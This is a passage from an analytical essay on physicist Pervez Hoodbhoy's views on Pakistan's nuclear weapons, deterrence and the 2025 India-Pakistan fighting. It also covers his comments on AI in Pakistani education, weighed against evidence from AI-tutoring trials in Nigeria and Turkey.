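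In 1999 General Pervez Musharraf tried this at Kargil. He sent soldiers out of uniform, together with militants, to seize high ground on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India counter-attacked, no major power backed Pakistan, and Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw. Hoodbhoy told Khabar that Kargil was the first war caused by nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons probably made the Kargil plan look safer to Pakistan's generals, but the generals had been willing to take such risks before. Pakistan had no bomb in 1965, when Operation Gibraltar set off a war over Kashmir. Hoodbhoy cited that operation as an example of miscalculation in his 1998 talk.

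Hoodbhoy and Mian also argue that the bomb protects militant groups such as Lashkar-e-Tayyiba. India did not go to war after militants attacked its parliament in 2001 or after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. Supporters of the bomb cite this restraint as proof that deterrence works. Hoodbhoy and Mian think it leaves the militants free to attack again, and that one of their attacks could eventually bring disaster on Pakistan.

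The bomb's protection cannot by itself determine how much support the militants get, though. Hoodbhoy remembers banners at QAU before September 2001 that invited students to join the jihad in Kashmir. He told Khabar that infiltration had since fallen greatly, and credited the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that polices terrorist financing. Pakistan's arsenal was growing throughout those years.

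Hoodbhoy worries more about accidents and misread signals than about a deliberate attack. In 1998 he thought it unlikely that either government would start a nuclear war after serious deliberation, and far more likely that one would grow out of a crisis. Brasstacks, an Indian military exercise of 1986–87, nearly led to a war that neither side wanted. He told Spencer that Pakistan's newer battlefield weapons add to the danger because the army must spread control over them more widely.

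One of Hoodbhoy's examples is doubtful. Many Pakistanis believe that India backed down in 1990 because Pakistan had begun loading nuclear weapons onto F-16s. In 1998 Hoodbhoy said that this "probably never occurred, but the myth lives on". Yet Sarwar's account of a talk Hoodbhoy gave at MIT in 2013 includes the story as something Pakistan "reportedly" did.

Deterrence also requires leaders to regard the likely losses as unbearable. Around 1990 General Shamim Alam Khan, then chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs of Staff, summoned Hoodbhoy to ask about accidental war and the locks that prevent unauthorised use. When Hoodbhoy said that a nuclear war would wipe out Pakistan, the general called this nonsense and asked him to estimate the deaths from a hundred Indian bombs. Hoodbhoy estimated 13 per cent of 130 million people, or about 17 million. By his account, the general was triumphant because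 he thought Pakistan could recover from that. The story rests on Hoodbhoy's memory, but it does not flatter him, since his own estimate disproved his claim that Pakistan would be wiped out.

He has exaggerated at other times. The Dartmouth's *Some fear tests will lead to war* (1998) quotes him saying nuclear weapons may eventually kill "a billion and a half people", more than lived in India and Pakistan at the time.

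Hoodbhoy and Mian also warn of the danger from insiders. They report that more than 20,000 troops guard Pakistan's nuclear sites, but note that militants had inside help in several attacks on heavily guarded bases, including the army's headquarters. Physics Today's *The global risks of Pakistan’s A-bomb* (2009) reported that experts worried less about fighters from the hills than about educated radicals who might work in the nuclear programme. Some of Hoodbhoy's own students would go on to work there.

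Akhtar (2026), in *Pakistan's nuclear realities versus alarmist myths*, answers such fears by citing Pakistan's "impeccable record" of protecting its nuclear assets and the safeguards it has strengthened since the early 2000s. No one is known to have stolen a Pakistani weapon. But A. Q. Khan, a senior insider, sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. His network came to light in 2003, so it is better evidence about the older safeguards than about the present ones.

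### What the weapons cost

Hoodbhoy and Mian cite estimates that Pakistan spends $2–3 billion a year on its nuclear programme, while a 2011 government survey found that more than 58 per cent of its people were short of food. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen and Korda estimate that the country has about 170 warheads and could have 200 by the late 2020s.

Hoodbhoy and Mian expect further savings from disarmament because Pakistan could also cut its conventional forces. They argue that India had far stronger forces for about four decades but did not invade Pakistan or coerce it in any significant way. This is hard to accept because an Indian invasion in 1971 helped to split the country in two. They reply that the Bengalis of East Pakistan had good reasons to rebel, which is true, but Pakistani generals will still remember the invasion.

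Hoodbhoy's 1998 economic forecast was also wrong. He warned that if Pakistan answered India's tests with its own, sanctions would shatter its economy. Pakistan tested 16 days later and its economy survived, partly because Saudi Arabia sent it 50,000 barrels of free oil a day. In *Our Blind Nuclear Prophets*, Hoodbhoy accused the establishment's experts of getting every major prediction about the subcontinent's weapons wrong, with rare exceptions.

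Hoodbhoy made further predictions in three newspaper articles in January 2012, which Physics Today's *US-educated Pakistani physicist and political observer presses compatriots on the bomb* (2012) summarised. He thought Pakistan was building more bombs partly so that the United States could not seize them all, and partly because foreign lenders would not dare let a nuclear state collapse. He also expected Iran to get the bomb within a few years. He thought Saudi Arabia would then want one too and, lacking the scientists, would turn to Pakistan. In his view, Pakistan should not get involved.

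By 2016 Hoodbhoy believed that Iran had largely given up its weapons programme. Saudi Arabia turned to Pakistan anyway, and in September 2025 the two countries signed a pact that treats an attack on one as an attack on both. RUSI's *The Saudi-Pakistan Nuclear Agreement. The Same But Very Different* interprets the pact as an old secret nuclear deal made public.

### Deterrence and the example of Ukraine

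Bashir (2026), a former press secretary to Pakistan's president, concedes that nuclear weapons have not ended conflict but argues that they have made full-scale war much less likely. Nautilus Institute's *ESCALATION DYNAMICS UNDER THE NUCLEAR SHADOW* (2026) lists six conflicts and crises since the 1998 tests, in 1999, 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. None became a full-scale war, and the institute has no doubt that deterrence played a part. Dawn's *THE INDIA-PAKISTAN DOOMSDAY MACHINE* counts only two major ground clashes between nuclear powers, Kargil and the Chinese-Soviet border fighting of 1969.

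This is real evidence that the weapons make leaders cautious. It is much weaker evidence that they are safe to keep. If each crisis carries a probability p of nuclear war, the chance of getting through n crises without one is

$$P=(1-p)^n$$

If each crisis carried a one-in-ten risk, two countries would still get through six in a row about 53 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the true risk, but getting through six crises does not rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable.

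Supporters of deterrence also disagree about what would count as failure. The columnist Haider (2013), in *A cut-off point for nuclear weapons?*, wrote that nuclear weapons exist only to prevent wars and have failed if one breaks out. He also rejected battlefield nuclear weapons. But according to an essay in Dawn, deterrence predicts either no war or a confined one. By that standard, deterrence succeeded at Kargil, and only an all-out war could prove the theory wrong.

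Khabar's interviewer raised the case of Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and which Russia later invaded. Many people conclude that Ukraine would have been in a stronger position if it had kept the weapons. The comparison with Pakistan is imperfect, because Moscow kept control of the launch codes, but it is the obvious objection to asking Pakistan to disarm.

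Hoodbhoy replied with the example of South Asia. He said that if India had not tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan would not have started its nuclear programme. Without nuclear weapons, he argued, Pakistan could not have harboured terrorists, because India would have attacked and "wiped them out", and the Kargil conflict would never have happened.

The first step conflicts with his own history of the programme, in which Bhutto gave the order in 1972. He and Mian thought it quite possible that Bhutto would have started it even without the defeat of 1971. The answer also doesn't address the question, because Hoodbhoy imagined a subcontinent in which neither country had ever built a bomb, whereas Ukraine gave up its weapons while Russia kept its own. A Pakistani general who hears that India would otherwise have attacked may well decide that the bomb was worth building. Hoodbhoy and Mian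 are more convincing in 2014, when they accept that Pakistani disarmament will realistically also mean dealing with the weapons of India and every other nuclear state.

### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Pakistan at the Crossroads* (2025), carried out nine strikes on Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir early on 7 May. The Nation (2025) reported four days of air strikes, long-range artillery fire and drone swarms, with no direct clash of ground troops. A ceasefire brokered by the United States followed on 10 May. Ahuja and White (2025), in *The India-Pakistan Crisis Reveals Shifting Geopolitical Realities*, call the conflict the most serious fighting between the two countries in more than 50 years.

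Pervaiz notes in *One Year After Pahalgam* that India's strikes in May 2025 were the first deep strikes across the international border since both countries tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan's official doctrine of "full-spectrum deterrence" was supposed to prevent aggression at every level, but it did not prevent these strikes. The strikes also weaken Hoodbhoy's claim that the bomb protects militants from retaliation, since India retaliated. The more modest case for deterrence, that it keeps conflicts from escalating, still stands because this one stayed limited, although American diplomacy may deserve much of the credit.

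His warning about misread signals holds up better. Tasleem (2026) points out in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* that India could have mistaken any Pakistani missile, even one with a conventional warhead, for the start of a nuclear attack. Near the end of the fighting, reports spread that Pakistan had called, or was about to call, a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons. India's foreign secretary told parliament on 19 May that Pakistan had made no nuclear signals, according to Down To Earth's *Nuclear weapons cannot be relied on to keep peace*. But news of such a meeting can act as a signal even if no one intends it to.

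Hoodbhoy criticised both governments in Khabar. He was fairly certain that Pakistan's army had not ordered the massacre, and thought there was an 80 per cent chance that a fanatical Kashmiri group was responsible. He said Pakistan should have expressed solidarity with India and promised to hunt down the killers. But he understood India's suspicions, because he blamed Pakistan's military intelligence service for the Mumbai attacks.

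He considered India's response vastly out of proportion. Its threat to suspend the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's rivers between the two countries, alarmed him most. He had no doubt that Pakistan would attack the dams if India cut off the water. India would destroy Pakistan's dams in return, and the two countries would then attack missile sites, nuclear stores and reactors.

In the same interview he said that outside pressure works on Pakistan but military pressure does not. This seems hard to reconcile with his claim that India would have wiped out the militants if Pakistan had no bomb. He may mean that military pressure fails because Pakistan has the bomb, but he did not say so.

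Tasleem sees a change in Pakistan since the fighting. In May 2026 the state celebrated the first anniversary of the clash with posters of soldiers and generals, while the anniversary of the 1998 tests passed almost unnoticed. She concludes that the army now has more to gain from advertising its conventional forces. Her evidence for a recent change is weaker than it appears, because Hoodbhoy described the celebrations of the tests as "barely audible" in May 2016, when the same party was in power.

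Hoodbhoy's comments in 2026 have been more about the army's power than its warheads. In April he told Open, in *Asim Munir is now where Zia was in 1979 and Musharraf post-9/11* (2026), that the fighting had helped the army chief, Asim Munir, become field marshal, and that army rule over Pakistan "seems assured for a long time to come". Pakistan was then mediating between the United States and Iran, and he thought its pact with Saudi Arabia made it partisan in those talks.

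## Comments on artificial intelligence

Hoodbhoy's reported comments on artificial intelligence (AI) are few and mostly concern education. The clearest come from a panel discussion in November 2024 and a speech in August 2025, both in Karachi. By the time of the panel, students had been using ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a model trained on large amounts of text, for about two years.

The Black Hole, his community space in Islamabad, hosted earlier talks on the subject by other speakers. Its programme lists a talk by Rashid Saleem on 4 February 2023, "Will ChatGPT Turn Out to be a Storm in a Teacup?" In March Saleem compared machine learning with human understanding. In May he and Shahryar Khan asked whether we are prepared for AGI (artificial general intelligence), a machine that could do most intellectual work as well as a person. Hoodbhoy's own talks that spring were on physics, probability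 and Bertrand Russell.

Neither newspaper account of the Karachi events reports Hoodbhoy's view on whether chatbots understand what they write, or whether advanced AI could endanger humanity. In 2025 he told Khabar that humanity has "two big enemies", religious fanaticism and extreme nationalism. He was answering a question about American politics, so the fact that he didn't mention AI is weak evidence of his views on it.

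### Will AI change Pakistan's schools?

The panel was part of School of Tomorrow, a two-day conference that Beaconhouse, a private school network, opened on 2 November 2024. Its theme was generative AI, which produces text and images. Dawn's *17th edition of school of tomorrow conference begins* reports that some of the panellists were AI avatars. Business Recorder (2024) lists Hoodbhoy among the speakers, along with Jazib Zahir, an IT expert.

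The News International's *AI, Faiz and the fight for our words* describes a disagreement between Hoodbhoy and Zahir about AI in education. Zahir called AI "a game-changer at every level in education" and said it was not just for wealthy people. Hoodbhoy did not think it would cause "any kind of significant change in Pakistan's educational system", because that would take "a change in our social values". The writer, who works with Beaconhouse, quotes only these fragments, so Hoodbhoy may have given reasons she left out.

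Hoodbhoy's 2023 complaint that memorising is enough for high marks suggests one obstacle to learning from chatbots. A chatbot can explain Newton's laws in many ways, but pupils have little reason to ask for more than one explanation if their examiners want the textbook's wording.

Language is a weak point in Hoodbhoy's argument. Chatbots translate quickly and cheaply, so they could ease the shortage of translations he complained of in 2007. At the same conference, the educationist Sohail Naqvi warned that the models learn mainly from text produced by "the Western bloc", and called this a form of digital colonisation. This is a reason to worry about what Pakistani students will read, but the translations could still be useful.

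Athar Osama, who was on the panel with Hoodbhoy and Zahir, said that Pakistan mainly produces low-level knowledge workers and that AI will affect their work most. If Osama is right, AI could matter a great deal to Pakistan even if Hoodbhoy is also right about the schools, because unchanged schools would keep training people for jobs that are disappearing.

### Evidence from AI tutoring

A World Bank trial in Nigeria, published in 2025, is good evidence against Hoodbhoy's pessimism. Martín De Simone and colleagues offered students in their first year of senior secondary school an after-school English programme. For six weeks the students worked with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, while teachers guided the sessions. The researchers chose at random who could take part. They then tested both groups on English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and reported the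 difference as an effect size:

$$d=\frac{\bar x_{\text{programme}}-\bar x_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

Here the two averages are the groups' mean marks and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely marks vary between students. The effect was 0.31 on the whole test and 0.23 on English alone. If the marks follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.23 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The researchers equated the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that partly reflects how little students learn in an ordinary year.

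The pupils made these gains without Nigeria's social values having to change first. That makes "any kind of significant change" too strong if Hoodbhoy meant what individual pupils can learn. But the control group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours of guided English rather than from the chatbot. Students who started with better marks also gained more. Hoodbhoy was talking about the system, and the programme did not change the school's ordinary lessons or examinations.

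Students can also use a chatbot to avoid learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chat window scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than a control group that had only books and notes, but 17 per cent lower on an examination taken without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers. They scored 127 per cent higher than the control group in practice and about the same in the examination.

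Neither trial compared students who had learned by rote with students who had not, and Hoodbhoy is not on record as saying whether he thinks chatbots would help or harm the learning of either group. The Turkish result is more worrying for Pakistan because students who have always earned marks by reproducing answers can easily get those answers from an ordinary chatbot.

Pakistan is starting to adopt an AI tutor of its own choosing, Khanmigo, built by Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers free online lessons. According to CW Pakistan, pupils in Islamabad's schools will get AI tutoring through Khan Academy, at first only in schools with an IT lab. The News International's *Khan Academy Pakistan, Akhuwat partner to pilot AI-powered teaching assistant* reports an agreement to try Khanmigo in schools run by Akhuwat, a large Pakistani non-profit. The Akhuwat pilot gives some support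 to Zahir's claim that AI is not only for the wealthy, but both reports describe plans and give no results.

Khan Academy's founder has himself become cautious about what Khanmigo can do. Khan wrote in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that his organisation has to be honest about "what is not working yet", particularly if it wants to help students whom schools already serve badly.

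The News International cites a UNICEF estimate that 22.8 million Pakistani children aged 5 to 16 are out of school, where a tutor in a school computer lab cannot reach them. The estimate supports Hoodbhoy's forecast better than his explanation for it. A government could build schools and equip labs without waiting for social values to change, though he might reply that its failure to do so reflects those values.

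### Homework, examinations and Olympiad medals

Hoodbhoy spoke about AI again on 22 August 2025, at the launch of a science talent search run by NED University of Engineering and Technology in Karachi. University students can enter projects in AI and other fields. According to Dawn's *Dr Pervez Hoodbhoy slams Pakistan’s obsolete education system* (2025), he said that physics teachers all over the world now face students who get AI to solve their assignments.

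Hoodbhoy had recognized, or at least begun to mention, one important effect of AI on education. This need not contradict what he said in 2024, since chatbots can undermine good assignments without improving poor schools. He was certainly right about the assignments. A month earlier, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are much harder than most undergraduate homework.

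Other teachers in Pakistan describe the same problem. *AI and Educational Elitism* (2024), from the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics, cites Nadia Agha, a professor at Shah Abdul Latif University in Khairpur. She notes that students have always plagiarised, but now use ChatGPT for everything, including research, without the skills to judge whether its answers are accurate or even logical. In The News International's *Worrying inroads in academia*, a teacher of media writing at LUMS is surprised that some writing students use AI to summarise long chapters.

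Shifting marks from homework, which chatbots can do, to supervised examinations could make matters worse in Pakistan, because the examinations there, by Hoodbhoy's account, reward only memory. The examination questions would have to change as well. The kind of test he proposed for university teachers would suit students too if it set unfamiliar problems under supervision, since neither a chatbot nor a good memory would be much help.

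In a speech, Hoodbhoy used results from the International Physics Olympiad to compare Pakistan with India. He said he had asked ChatGPT that day for Pakistan's record, and it had given him "a factual list": no gold medals in 20 years, one silver and five bronze. For India, it reported that 42 per cent of competitors over 30 years had won gold, another 42 per cent silver, and the rest bronze.

A team has at most five members, so if Pakistan sent a full team every year, about 6 per cent of its competitors won a medal. The gap with India is very large if the figures are right. But India first entered in 1998, only 27 years before the speech, so at least one detail was wrong or loosely rounded. Dawn cites no other source for the numbers. This is an odd lapse for someone who has argued for decades that science depends on checking claims, whoever makes them. The comparison is also weak evidence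 about ordinary schools, because a team of five reflects how a country selects and coaches its best students.

Hoodbhoy recommended science competitions and a general reform of education. He also wanted online material to replace Pakistan's textbooks, which he said incompetent people write for large profits. He said Finland no longer has textbooks, but Finnish schools still use them, and the town of Riihimäki went back to paper books in 2024 after years of relying on laptops. Putting lessons online would also bring students closer to the chatbots he had just complained about, and Dawn does not report how he would deal with that.

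Official policy has changed faster than the examinations. In 2024, according to PIDE, the HEC treated the use of AI as plagiarism and recommended only detection software. In February 2026 it ordered a compulsory course on AI. Three months later, in a letter to Dawn from Karachi titled *AI's challenge and dilemma of faculty*, Abbas (2026) still found the universities' policies vague. Abbas wrote that teachers can easily spot AI work by its American English, "but the arguments never end", and wondered whether students should go back to doing all their work in notebooks. Notebooks would help only if students wrote in them in class, since at home they could copy a chatbot's answer by hand.
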